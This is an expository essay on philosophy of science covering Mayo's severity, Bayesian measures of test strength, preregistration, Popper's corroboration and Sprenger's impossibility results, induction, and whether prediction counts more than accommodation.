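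Glymour points out in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that severity does not always improve as data accumulate. Suppose the engineers assess the claim "above 153" when the true mean is exactly 153, so the claim is false. The severity they calculate is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, however many readings they take. If they accept every claim with a severity above 0.95, they will wrongly accept this one 5% of the time. They can avoid this by moving the threshold closer to 1 as the sample grows, but Glymour shows that no single rate of increase works for all the values the mean might have. The difficulty arises only when the true value lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. As readings accumulated, the severity of "above 153" would approach 0 if the true mean were 152.9 and 1 if it were 153.1.

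### A Bayesian measure

Bayesians measure evidence by the Bayes factor, which depends only on the results actually observed. Mayo objects that it ignores how easily the experiment could have misled us, for example because the researchers kept collecting data until they liked the outcome. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that it does, but they think severity matters when scientists choose their hypotheses and plan the experiment. In their view, a test is severe if the hypotheses make specific and sharply different predictions, because the experiment will then probably produce strong evidence for one hypothesis over another.

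They measure the value of such a test by the expected size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor. To calculate this, one takes the logarithm of the Bayes factor for each possible result, ignores its sign, multiplies it by the probability of that result, and adds up the products. Ignoring the sign means a result that favours a hypothesis by 10 to 1 counts as much as one that tells against it by 10 to 1.

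Van Dongen and colleagues imagine a trial for military veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Half of the patients receive psychotherapy, and the other half receive the same psychotherapy plus the drug MDMA. A vague hypothesis is that the success rate is between 0 and 50% for psychotherapy alone and between 50% and 100% for the combined treatment. A specific hypothesis narrows these ranges to between 20% and 30% and between 70% and 80%. The researchers compare each hypothesis with an open model in which either treatment may have any success rate. The vague hypothesis allows a quarter of the pairs of rates that the open model allows, and the specific one allows a hundredth.

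Suppose the results fit both hypotheses perfectly, with a quarter of the patients recovering on psychotherapy alone and three quarters on the combined treatment.

| Hypothesis | Patients per treatment | Bayes factor if the results fit perfectly | Expected size of the log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 20 | 16.53 | 6.32 |
| Vague | 20 | 3.89 | 3.14 |
| Specific | 4 | 4.37 | 1.61 |
| Vague | 4 | 2.64 | 1.25 |

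The specific hypothesis gets more support from eight patients than the vague one gets from forty. More patients would hardly help the vague hypothesis, because its Bayes factor against the open model cannot exceed 4. The limit for the specific hypothesis is 100.

The last column gives the average value of the test before anyone knows the results. With twenty patients per treatment, the specific hypothesis scores 6.32, but its best possible Bayes factor is 16.53, which has a natural logarithm of only 2.8. The average must therefore come mainly from results that count heavily against the hypothesis. For example, if ten of the twenty patients on each treatment recovered, the Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis would be exactly 1, but the same result would count against the specific hypothesis by about 15 to 1. The specific hypothesis gives a better test largely because it is easier to refute,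 which is why Popper valued bold hypotheses.

Van Dongen and colleagues also want researchers to check in advance how often an experiment would produce misleading evidence. They describe a comparison of two groups of 36 people, in which a Bayes factor above 3 counts as evidence for an effect and one below 1/3 as evidence against it. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, the researchers have a 9.6% chance of finding evidence against it and a 55.1% chance of finding nothing conclusive. With 190 people in each group, these chances fall to 0.2% and 1%. A Bayesian can therefore control errors too, but only when designing the experiment, because the same results give the same Bayes factor however well the experiment was planned.

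### Specific claims and explicit rivals

Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's definition gives a hypothesis no credit for being specific. Her own figures support this objection. "Above 149" is less specific than "above 151" and follows from it, but it has a severity of 0.999 against 0.84. The vaguer of two such claims always has the higher severity, much as "all planets move in ellipses" is always at least as probable as "all planets move in circles".

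In a book published four years before their paper, Mayo argues that bold theories can do better than this suggests. If a theory has more content, its flaws are more likely to be found, so it may earn a higher severity overall if it survives. That is plausible for a theory that faces many different tests, since each gives it another chance to fail. But it is an informal judgement about the whole series of tests, and is not reflected in the severity she calculates for a single set of readings.

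Van Dongen and colleagues also object that a test is severe only in comparison with a rival hypothesis, which Mayo's definition does not require. One white swan is enough to favour "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it takes a large sample to distinguish the same claim from "fewer than 80% of swans are white". In their version of the water-plant example, the normal temperature is 100 degrees instead of 150, and the readings again average 152. The severity of "above 153" is still 0.16, because the calculation does not use the normal temperature. They think this cannot be right, since water that is 52 degrees too hot and close to an emergency obviously calls for action.

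This example is less damaging than it looks. The claim "above 150" still has a severity of 0.98, so Mayo's method shows that the water is at least fifty degrees too hot. The readings do not show that it is above 153, but that would be true whatever the normal temperature was. Whether to act is a separate question, and Mayo says that answering it would also require weighing the losses.

Suppose we compare the hypothesis that the mean is exactly 153 with the hypothesis that it is exactly 150. An average of 152 is one standard error from the first and two from the second, which makes it about 4.5 times more probable on the first. The Bayes factor therefore favours 153, although "above 153" has a severity of only 0.16. Mayo replies to such comparisons that the two hypotheses may not be the only possibilities, so one can fit the data better than the other without having been well tested. Here,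 a mean of 152 would fit the readings better than either. Van Dongen and colleagues would reply that scientists should use what they already know to choose the rivals. If engineers knew that the mean is 150 when the cooling system works and 153 when it fails, they would be right to compare just those two. The Bayesian measure therefore seems better when scientists can list the serious rivals, and Mayo's when they cannot.

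### Testing a whole theory

Mayo's definition is harder to apply to a theory like Newton's than to a claim about the temperature of water. Her second condition requires that the theory would probably have failed the test if it were false, but a theory can be false in many ways. Newton's theory is false in the way that Einstein's implies, and it still led Galle to Neptune. By Mayo's definition, then, his discovery was a severe test of the more limited claim that there was an unknown planet near the predicted position, but not of Newton's theory as a whole.

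Mayo accepts that severe tests begin with limited claims of this kind, and she thinks scientists can work up from them to general theories. One of her examples is kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed at the time that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Stanley Prusiner found only protein in his preparations and at first thought he had made a mistake. But ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants, which destroy viruses and bacteria, did not destroy this agent, while substances that break down proteins did. Mayo argues that at least one of the treatments that kill viruses and bacteria would have destroyed the agent if it had contained nucleic acid. The claim that it had none therefore passed a severe test, although no one calculated a probability, and this overturned a general principle of biology.

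Overturning a general theory in this way is easier than supporting one. According to Rubin, Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that Mayo cannot build up support for a theory from tests of its parts. If a theory passes only when all its local claims pass, it is less likely to pass than any one of them. If ten independent claims each have a 0.95 probability of passing, the probability that all ten pass is only about 0.6. So the more of its claims passed, the worse supported the theory would seem. Rubin replied that they had misunderstood what Mayo measures, though he removed the reply from the published article after a reviewer objected. Her severity depends on how likely a false theory would have been to pass, and that probability falls as the number of tests grows.

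Rubin's reply is right but incomplete, because how fast the probability falls depends on what is wrong with the theory. Suppose that each test would catch a false claim 95% of the time. A theory whose ten local claims are all false has about one chance in ten trillion of passing ten independent tests. If only one claim is false and the other nine pass, the theory has a 5% chance of surviving, and testing more true claims does not reduce that chance. Physicists could have gone on confirming Newton's predictions for slow bodies in weak gravity for centuries without learning that the theory fails elsewhere. To test the whole theory severely, they needed some idea of where it might be wrong, which a rival theory such as Einstein's provided.

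### Preregistration

The choice of definition matters in practice for preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a dated document before they carry out a study. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued that the purpose of preregistration is to let others judge how severely a study tested its prediction. He and his colleagues draw on both Popper and Mayo to defend the practice. Rubin replies that preregistration can serve this purpose only on Mayo's definition, and only if researchers are not allowed to depart from their plans.

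Preregistration helps readers judge how severe a test is, as Mayo defines severity. Suppose that researchers plan three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of giving a significant result when there is no effect, and report only the one that succeeds. If there is no effect, their chance of getting at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The minimum severity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.86, but readers can't know this unless they know about the other two tests, which the preregistered plan lists.

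Popper's ratio contains only the hypothesis, the evidence and the background knowledge. Rubin argues that researchers' private reasons for choosing them do not affect the ratio, even if they searched through many results and then invented a hypothesis to fit one. Readers can check whether the reported result was improbable and whether an accepted rival predicted something else. Mayo thinks people who pick out favourable results are not sincerely trying to find flaws in their claims. Rubin answers that Popper left critics to judge publicly whether a test was sincere, so the researchers' motives do not matter.

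Rubin is right about motives, but readers also need to know what the evidence was. Suppose that the three tests use different measures of health to test the same hypothesis, that a treatment works. Each test has a probability of 0.8 of giving a significant result if the hypothesis is true, and 0.05 on background knowledge alone. If the researchers report only the successful test, Popper's ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16. If they report one success and two failures, it is (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 0.7, so the evidence as a whole counts slightly against the treatment. Other scientists cannot criticise the omission of tests they have never heard of, so preregistration can improve judgements of severity on Popper's definition too, when the unreported tests bear on the same hypothesis. Rubin's argument is stronger when the tests concern different hypotheses, because the failure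 of one treatment may have no bearing on whether another works.

Rubin's second argument is against the common advice to treat preregistration as "a plan, not a prison". Suppose researchers plan to use Student's t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages, which assumes that both groups vary equally. They find that the groups vary unequally and switch to Welch's version of the test, which does not need that assumption. The switch is sensible, but Mayo's severity depends on what the researchers would do over many repetitions of the study. Other samples would have other unexpected features and lead to other changes, so nobody can say how many different tests the procedure includes or how often it would go wrong. Rubin concludes that a plan that permits such changes gives readers no better idea of severity than no plan.

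Such changes are very common. Rubin cites studies that found at least one deviation from the plan in 59% of 98 preregistered psychology studies, 93% of a smaller set of 27, 84% of 92 neuroscience articles and 87% of 31 trials of exercise for cancer patients. Lakens has proposed that readers can still assess a deviation by considering which other analyses the researchers could have defended and what results those would have given. Rubin objects that this leaves out the changes that other samples would have required.

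Rubin shows that the exact error rate is unknown, but it need not be high, and readers can still put limits on it. If two tests each have a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is at most 10%, and it is usually much closer to 5% when both make nearly the same comparison on the same data. A preregistered plan also lets readers see whether the researchers changed only the version of the t-test or replaced the outcome they had promised to measure. Replacing the outcome gives them much more freedom to find a significant result by chance.

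## What has a hypothesis earned by passing severe tests?

Most people rely on a hypothesis more once it has passed a severe test. Popper held that passing adds only to the hypothesis's corroboration, which is a record of how it has done in past tests and implies nothing about how it will do in future ones. Yet he also advised people to act on the best-tested theory they have, and his critics have asked how he could defend that advice.

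### Proving its mettle

Popper explained corroboration, or how a hypothesis may "prove its mettle", in section 82 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. For a hypothesis to be corroborated, scientists must have tried hard to refute it and failed. The lack of a refutation is not enough, since anyone can invent theories that agree with every observation so far.

The number of favourable cases does not show how severely a hypothesis was tested. Popper compared "all crows are black" with the hypothesis that the electron has the charge that the physicist Robert Millikan measured. People have presumably seen black crows far more often than physicists have measured the electron's charge, but Popper considered Millikan's hypothesis better corroborated. It gives an exact figure, so almost any other result would have contradicted it. Another black crow is no surprise in a place where all previous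 crows have been black. Popper also thought that a theory's first successes count most and that further ones soon add very little, unless they are in a new field.

A statement about how well a theory is corroborated follows logically from the theory and the observation reports that scientists have accepted by a certain date. Popper could therefore say that he was not using induction, because such a statement does not go beyond what has already happened. Corroboration, unlike truth, always needs a date, which is why we can call a theory "hardly corroborated so far" but would not call it "hardly true so far". New observations can turn a good record into a bad one, but not the reverse, because Popper normally treated a well-tested refutation as final.

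### Popper's formula

In 1934 Popper thought that scientists could compare degrees of corroboration only roughly. In the 1950s he proposed a formula, which takes background knowledge for granted throughout:

C(H, E) = [P(E given H) − P(E)] / [P(E given H) + P(E) − P(E given H) × P(H)].

The score is positive if the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable, and zero if it makes no difference. The score is −1 if the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, so it cannot be a probability. The maximum score is 1 − P(H), reached only if the evidence proves the hypothesis. Since 1 − P(H) is also Popper's measure of content, a bolder hypothesis has a higher maximum score. Popper meant the formula, like his measure of severity, to apply only to evidence from sincere attempts at refutation, and later followers such as Rowbottom also insist on this.

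Suppose that a hypothesis with an initial probability of 0.1 entails a result that had a probability of 0.2, and that the result occurs. Popper's formula for corroboration gives the hypothesis a score of 0.8/(1.2 − 0.1), or about 0.73. If a bolder hypothesis with an initial probability of 0.01 entails the same result, it scores 0.8/(1.2 − 0.01), or about 0.67. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, points out that whenever two hypotheses predict the same evidence equally well, the formula gives the higher score to the one that was more probable to begin with. Popper, however, said that corroboration should increase with content.

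Popper had a reason for this feature. The wave theory of light, together with some auxiliary assumptions, entails the pattern of bright and dark bands that light makes after passing through two narrow slits. So does the wave theory combined with the claim that the chicken came before the egg. The combination says more and is less probable, but the experiment did not test the chicken claim, so the combination should not be better corroborated than the wave theory alone. If the two claims were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, the wave theory would score 0.73 and the combination 0.67, as in the example. Similarly, Norton observes in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper’s Anti-inductivism* that Newton's mechanics passed its tests for centuries, but that Newton's claim that there is an absolute state of rest deserved none of the credit.

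Boldness can still help a hypothesis indirectly, because a less probable hypothesis can pass more severe tests. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 cannot entail a result less probable than 0.1, so correctly predicting a result it entails can give it a score of at most 0.9. The hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 could entail a result with a probability of 0.02. If that result occurred, its score would be 0.98/(1.02 − 0.01), or about 0.97.

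### Sprenger's impossibility results

Sprenger wanted a better measure to help researchers interpret trials that find no significant difference between a drug and a placebo. Researchers who follow statistics textbooks conclude only that they have failed to show an effect, but they may also want to know how far the result supports the hypothesis that the drug does nothing. That hypothesis is precise, so a measure that took account of both its content and its predictive success would be useful. Sprenger proved that no measure can take account of both if it depends only on the three probabilities in Popper's formula and meets some other conditions that look reasonable.

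Sprenger's first proof uses a condition about predictive success. It applies to two hypotheses that cannot both be true, when the first makes the evidence at least as probable as the second does, and the evidence is no more probable if the first is false than if the second is false. If the probabilities differ in at least one of these comparisons, the first hypothesis should score higher. Sprenger then adds a very weak requirement favoring boldness. In at least one case where two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the less probable one should score at least as high as the other.

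These conditions conflict. Suppose the hypotheses with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 are rivals, and both entail a result whose probability is 0.2. If the first hypothesis is false, the probability of the result is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11. If the second is false, it is (0.2 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.19. The two hypotheses predict the result equally well, but the result would be more surprising if the first were false, so the first must score higher. The same reasoning works for any such pair, because ruling out the more probable hypothesis removes more of the reason to expect the result. Since the score depends only on the three probabilities, the bolder hypothesis always scores lower, whether or not the two are rivals.

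The second proof replaces the condition about predictive success with two others. The first is that irrelevant evidence should not change the score. If a psychologist is testing whether a high pitch makes voices easier to recognise, it should not matter that she also recorded which days the laboratory was busy. The second is that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis that entails the evidence should not raise its score. Sprenger shows that a bolder hypothesis can then never score higher than a more probable one that predicts the evidence equally well.

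To see why, suppose we add an irrelevant observation with a probability of one half to the evidence. This halves both P(E given H) and P(E) but should not change the score. A hypothesis that gives a probability of 0.5 to a result with a probability of 0.1 must therefore score the same as one that entails a result with a probability of 0.2. In this way, we can match every successful prediction with one in which the hypothesis entails the evidence. In that case, the bolder hypothesis has the same three probabilities as the more cautious one with some irrelevant claim attached. A measure that depends only on those probabilities therefore cannot give extra credit for real boldness without also giving it for padding.

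Popper could reply that he never needed a bonus for boldness, since bold hypotheses can earn high scores by passing harder tests. Sprenger thinks corroboration would then lose what distinguishes it from ordinary evidential support and may be redundant. He has a point, because Popper presented corroboration as an alternative to Bayesian measures, and some of those already go up when a hypothesis makes improbable evidence probable.

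Sprenger's own suggestion is to compare a hypothesis with a list of distinct rivals, or perhaps only with the rival that does best, rather than with its denial, which lumps all the alternatives together. Suppose that someone tests whether a coin is fair and gets 53% heads. How well the fair-coin hypothesis has done should not depend on what a coin that nearly always lands heads would have done, yet P(E) is an average that includes such coins. Under Sprenger's proposal, the hypothesis's degree of corroboration would depend on which rivals were on the list. He left the details for later, but the measure of severity he later published with van Dongen and Wagenmakers also compares stated hypotheses with each other.

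### Building a bridge

A better formula for corroboration would still only summarize past tests. Godfrey-Smith asks us to imagine engineers who can design a bridge using either a theory that has passed many tests or a new, untested one. Nobody has refuted either theory. Any sensible engineer would use the first, but Popper could not say that it was more likely to be true. Godfrey-Smith compares corroboration to an academic transcript, which lists what a student has done. The engineers need something more like a letter of recommendation, which also gives an opinion about how the student will do.

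The philosopher Wesley Salmon had pressed this objection since the 1960s. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) begins from the fact that reports of past observations entail nothing about the future. To deduce a prediction, we have to add a general theory. Infinitely many theories agree with the observations so far, and for any future outcome, at least one of them predicts it. One such theory might be that steel keeps its present strength until the day the bridge opens and then loses half of it. Popper would have dismissed this theory as contrived, but the engineers need a reason to think that contrived theories make worse predictions. Popper told them to prefer the best-corroborated theory, but he also wrote that corroboration "could not be used to predict future performance".

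Popper answered that theories make predictions even though statements about how well they are corroborated do not. Salmon accepted that a statement about past tests predicts nothing. But the rule "act on the best-corroborated theory" determines which predictions people will stake their lives on, so the rule still needs defending.

Norton restates the objection using the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which advises governments on climate science. The panel grades its findings by confidence and likelihood. In its 2021 report, for example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Governments can use such grades to decide how much to spend on avoiding further warming. Norton doubts that the panel could persuade them by saying only that nobody had yet refuted its predictions. His example shows that climate scientists rely on induction, but a follower of Popper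 could answer that it does not show they are justified in doing so.

Norton also argues that corroboration relies on induction. Popper counted a prediction as risky only if we would have expected something else without the theory, and Norton asks how we could know what to expect without induction. If an accepted rival theory entails a different result, Popper can answer that we deduce the expectation from that rival. Neptune is a harder case for him, because Challis could know that stars of that brightness were common near the predicted position only by generalising from the parts of the sky that astronomers had already mapped.

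### "Nothing better to go on"

John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, argued that someone who has to choose between two theories should choose the better-corroborated one, "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that the person has plenty of other things to go on, such as tossing a coin or choosing the theory with fewer letters. Watkins must have meant that there is no other rational basis for the choice, but this does not prove that corroboration is a rational basis.

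Popper replied that we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true. But we have to act, and he knew of nothing "more 'rational' than a well-conducted critical discussion", so he thought we should prefer the theory that has come out of such a discussion best. Salmon objected that a theory might be the best explanation of what has happened, or the most interesting one to test next, without being the best guide to whether a bridge will stand. He added that if no method of prediction has any justification, a believer in fortune cookies can also say that nothing is more rational than fortune cookies.

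Popper then turned from the theory to the proposed action. Engineers should put forward a design, let others criticise it, and build it if it survives. The critics will naturally use the best-tested theories, and a design that ignores those theories will not last long. This describes well how engineers work, but the same problem arises for the criticism, because objecting that a beam is too weak means predicting that it will break. When Popper asked himself why critics should use modern medicine, for example, and not phrenology, he answered that people should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism, which only applies the same advice to methods.

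David Miller, Popper's co-author on the 1983 proof, gives up looking for a justification. He holds that we can use argument to criticise a claim but never to support it, so passing a test adds nothing to a hypothesis's standing, although failing one may count heavily against it. On this view the engineers need only a design that nobody has a good objection to, not a reason to expect it to succeed. But nobody has refuted the new theory in Godfrey-Smith's example either. One could object that it is untested, but that is an objection only if passing tests improves a theory's standing.

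Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, accepts Popper's answer to Hume and concludes that Popper's practical advice contradicts that answer. In Frederick's view, rationality permits people to act either on the best-tested theory or against it. Scientists act against it whenever they try to bring about something it rules out, as Galileo did when he built a telescope although the best optical theory of the day implied that it could not work. This view is consistent, but it gives engineers no advice. Frederick remarks that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies need not jump from a tenth-storey window to do it. The obvious reason to choose a safer experiment is that the law will probably hold, but Frederick cannot give that reason.

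Alan Musgrave gives the most promising reply in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction* (2004). He breaks Hume's sceptical argument into two premises, that induction is invalid and that it is reasonable to believe only what one can justify. He accepts the first and rejects the second. He distinguishes a reason for the thing believed, which is evidence that it is true, from a reason for believing it, and he counts a theory's survival of serious criticism as a reason for believing it. He thinks that critics who accuse Popper of covertly relying on induction are tacitly assuming that reasonable belief requires justification, which Popper rejected.

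Musgrave is right that a belief can be reasonable without a proof that it is true or probable. But he has to say why surviving criticism makes a belief reasonable when coming out of a fortune cookie does not. If he answers that theories that have survived criticism tend to keep succeeding, he is using induction. If he gives no reason, he has adopted a rule whose followers would do much the same as inductivists. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, similarly concludes that critical rationalism as a whole either offers no solution to the problem of induction, as with Miller, or ends up with a version of induction, as with Musgrave.

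### A "whiff" of inductivism

Popper himself came close to admitting this. In a footnote to his 1974 replies to critics, he argued that it would be a highly improbable coincidence if a theory like Einstein's correctly predicted very precise measurements without there being some truth in it. He concluded that the theory was probably closer to the truth than its less successful competitors, though not that it was probably true. He called this closeness verisimilitude. He conceded that "there may be a 'whiff' of inductivism here", which came in with the assumption that reality is in some respects similar to what science tells us.

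W. H. Newton-Smith quotes the footnote in *Popper—the Irrational Rationalist*, a chapter of his book *The Rationality of Science* (1981), and answers that the whiff is really "a full-blown storm". As he reconstructs the argument, Popper assumes that modern theories are closer to the truth than older ones, observes that they are also better corroborated, and infers that corroboration is a sign of closeness to the truth. Newton-Smith thinks this uses induction twice, first to support the assumption and then to extend the link between corroboration and truth to new theories. Without induction, a theory that has passed every test may still contain more falsehood than a rival that has failed most of them, because the falsehood may be in parts of the theory that nobody has tested.

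Popper's formal definition of verisimilitude does not help him here. On this definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones. Newton-Smith points out that no two false theories can be compared in this way. If a theory has a false consequence, adding a true one also adds a new false one, the conjunction of the two. Similarly, removing a false consequence also removes a true one. Einstein expected his own theory to turn out false, and if it is, it cannot be closer to the truth than Newton's on this definition.

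The argument from coincidence can work without that definition, but then it looks very much like Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new theory has a 0.05 probability of being close to the truth. Its precise prediction has a 0.9 probability of coming true if the theory is close to the truth, and a 0.01 probability if it is not. When the prediction succeeds, the probability that the theory is close to the truth rises to about 0.83. Popper said his argument was not inductive in the way Carnap's was, because the theories that gain most from it were the least probable before testing. But the calculation still needs a starting probability above zero, as it did for the swans.

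Inductivists need such a starting point too, and they face Hume's question about what justifies it as much as Popper does. But they can at least tell the engineers why the tests on steel matter to the bridge. If Popper allowed himself to infer from a few successful predictions that Einstein's theory was probably closer to the truth than its rivals, he had no good reason to forbid the engineers the same kind of inference about steel.

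## Does it matter whether the prediction came before the evidence?

In section 83 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper attacked Keynes for calling the "peculiar virtue of prediction" "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that it matters how many cases agree with a hypothesis and how alike they are, but that it makes no difference whether someone proposed the hypothesis before or after examining them. For Keynes, a mere guess gains nothing from happening to come first. Popper called this view consistent, but again asked why Keynes would then go beyond the observations at all.

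That question does not refute Keynes, who never denied that a successful prediction supports a hypothesis. He denied only that it gives more support than the same observation would have given if it had come before the hypothesis. He also explained why prediction seems special, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes more fully than Popper did. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for it, and that reason adds to the support the evidence gives.

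Popper's worry still has some merit. Someone who has already seen the evidence can shape a hypothesis to fit it. Philosophers call this accommodation, and a hypothesis made this way seems to have been at no risk of refutation by that evidence.

### The date of the evidence

In the nineteenth century William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress the "ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to put much weight on them.

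If timing itself counts, the support for a theory can depend on chance events that have nothing to do with the theory. Einstein first calculated that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.87 seconds of arc. As the historian Stephen Brush recounts in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* (2010), German astronomers went to Crimea to check this figure at the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested them. Accurate measurements would have shown about twice the predicted shift. Einstein revised his theory and reached the larger figure in November 1915, and the 1919 expeditions confirmed it. If the astronomers had measured the shift in 1914, the final theory might have accommodated the bending of starlight instead of predicting it. It is hard to believe that the arrests made general relativity better supported, although they spared Einstein the suspicion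 that he had doubled his figure to fit the photographs.

Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's theory explained this too. If physicists gave extra credit for prediction, they should have ranked light bending above Mercury. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, checked the technical literature to see whether they did. In the first two or three years after the eclipse results, most physicists who commented in print treated the two as equally strong evidence. Over the next couple of decades, the experts came to regard Mercury as stronger, partly because the measurements were more accurate and partly because the calculation used a deeper part of the theory.

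Brush thinks the age of the Mercury problem also made it stronger evidence for Einstein's theory. Astronomers had spent decades trying to solve it with Newton's theory. Changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to something like 2.01, for instance, made the law fail for the other planets. A better explanation than Einstein's was therefore unlikely to turn up. By contrast, hardly anyone had tried to explain light bending before 1919, and critics soon suggested that an extended atmosphere around the Sun was refracting the light. Such an atmosphere would slow down passing comets, which does not happen, but Einstein's supporters did not rule out all the alternatives until about 1930.

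In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly rated light bending more highly because the prediction came first. Brush also cites one astronomer, Donald Menzel, who gave credit for timing. Physicists often say that a theory "predicts" a fact when they mean only that the theory entails it, which can hide how rarely they give credit for timing.

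However, Earman and Glymour (1980) found that British physicists knew about Einstein's success with Mercury before 1919 and were still not inclined to accept his theory. Brush's explanation is that the eclipse forced physicists to take seriously a theory they might otherwise have ignored. If that is right, and it is plausible, prediction would help a hypothesis get a hearing even if it added nothing to the evidence.

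### Evidence used to build the hypothesis

In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact can count as novel even if it was already known, as long as it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. His example was Mercury's orbit, which he thought Einstein had not used in constructing general relativity. Philosophers now usually call evidence use-novel if the theorist did not build the hypothesis to fit it. The physicist Arthur Compton used a similar idea when he claimed more credit for his own work on X-rays than for Einstein's on the photoelectric effect. He thought Einstein had invented light quanta to explain that effect, whereas the theory "had not been especially designed" for Compton's result.

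Zahar's example now looks doubtful. Brush reports that Earman and Glymour found a 1915 letter from Einstein to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld which strongly suggests that Einstein used Mercury in choosing his equations. If he did, and if using a fact cancels its support, then Mercury never supported general relativity, and only Einstein and Sommerfeld were in a position to know. Critics such as Jarrett Leplin object to making the standing of a theory depend on its author's private thoughts.

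John Worrall avoids this difficulty by asking whether the theorist needed the fact, not whether he used it. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, give the example of planets that seem to stop and move backwards for a while. Astronomers had known about this for centuries before Copernicus, but it follows directly from his claim that the Earth is itself a planet, which overtakes some of the others and is overtaken by the rest. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to work out the speeds of his circles from the backward motion itself. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's general idea but gives little or no support to Ptolemy's.

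Evidence used to build a hypothesis can still support part of it. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength a sodium lamp emits, but physicists can calculate it from the bands in the two-slit experiment. This measurement settles the wavelength for someone who already accepts the theory, but it gives no reason to accept the theory. Once the wavelength is fixed, however, the theory entails a particular result for a single slit, and observing that result supports the theory as a whole.

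Howson used Bayes' rule to explain this difference without mentioning dates or intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival theories each start with a probability of 0.1. The first entails an observation. The second has an adjustable quantity with ten equally probable values, only one of which agrees with the observation. After the observation, the first theory is ten times as probable as the second, because the observation had only a one in ten chance under the second. It makes no difference that someone can now set the quantity to the right value, or whether they found that value from the observation or by a lucky guess.

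Some philosophers have claimed that facts used to build a hypothesis can never support it. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who averages her students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and reports the result as the class average. She built this hypothesis entirely from the scores and would have found one to fit any scores. Yet it has passed a very severe test, because it could hardly have fitted these scores if it were false.

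Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. Researchers who picked out the strongest correlations afterwards would probably have found something to report even if no experience affected any trait. The teacher and these researchers both fitted their hypotheses to known facts, but only the teacher's method was unlikely to produce a false hypothesis. A known fact can therefore be a severe test of a hypothesis, sometimes even of one built from that fact.

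### A curve through five points

Others think a successful prediction matters because of what it shows about how someone arrived at the hypothesis. Patrick Maher imagined a person who watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the irregular sequence of results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. A second person writes down the same hundred results before seeing any of them, and the first 99 prove correct. Most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had initially put the probability that the second person had an infallible method at one in a trillion trillion, the odds after 99 successes would be more than 600,000 to 1 in favour of it.

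Marc Lange changed Maher's coin example so that heads and tails alternate. We would then trust both people about equally to predict the hundredth toss, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, the second person's success is our only evidence that there is a pattern. Worrall replies to both in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* and argues that Maher has not found any scientifically significant way that the order of theory and evidence matters. The second person would be just as impressive if someone had tossed the coin a week earlier in a locked room. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* accordingly defines prediction by what the predictor knew, not by when the event happened.

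Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the advantage of prediction differently. Measurements contain errors, and a hypothesis that follows the data too closely will fit both the errors and whatever the scientist is trying to measure. This is called overfitting.

Suppose a spring stretches by exactly one centimetre for each kilogram hung from it. A student hangs weights of one, two, three, four and five kilograms and measures stretches of 1.1, 1.9, 3.1, 3.9 and 5.1 centimetres, each with a small error. The best straight line misses every point slightly, but it predicts a stretch of 6.02 centimetres for six kilograms, very close to the true value of 6. A curve with five adjustable quantities can pass through all five points, but it predicts 9.1 centimetres for six kilograms.

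Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to decide between such curves. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of a given kind assigns to the data, minus the number of adjustable quantities in that kind of curve. If the student's measurements have a standard error of 0.1 centimetres, the wavy curve scores 2.4 higher than the line on fit. But the wavy curve has five adjustable quantities and the line has two, so the line's overall score is 0.6 higher.

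A prediction can expose overfitting without this calculation. If the student had used a curve with four adjustable quantities to fit the first four points exactly, she would have predicted 3.5 centimetres for the fifth weight. The best straight line through those four points predicts 4.9, much closer to the 5.1 she measured.

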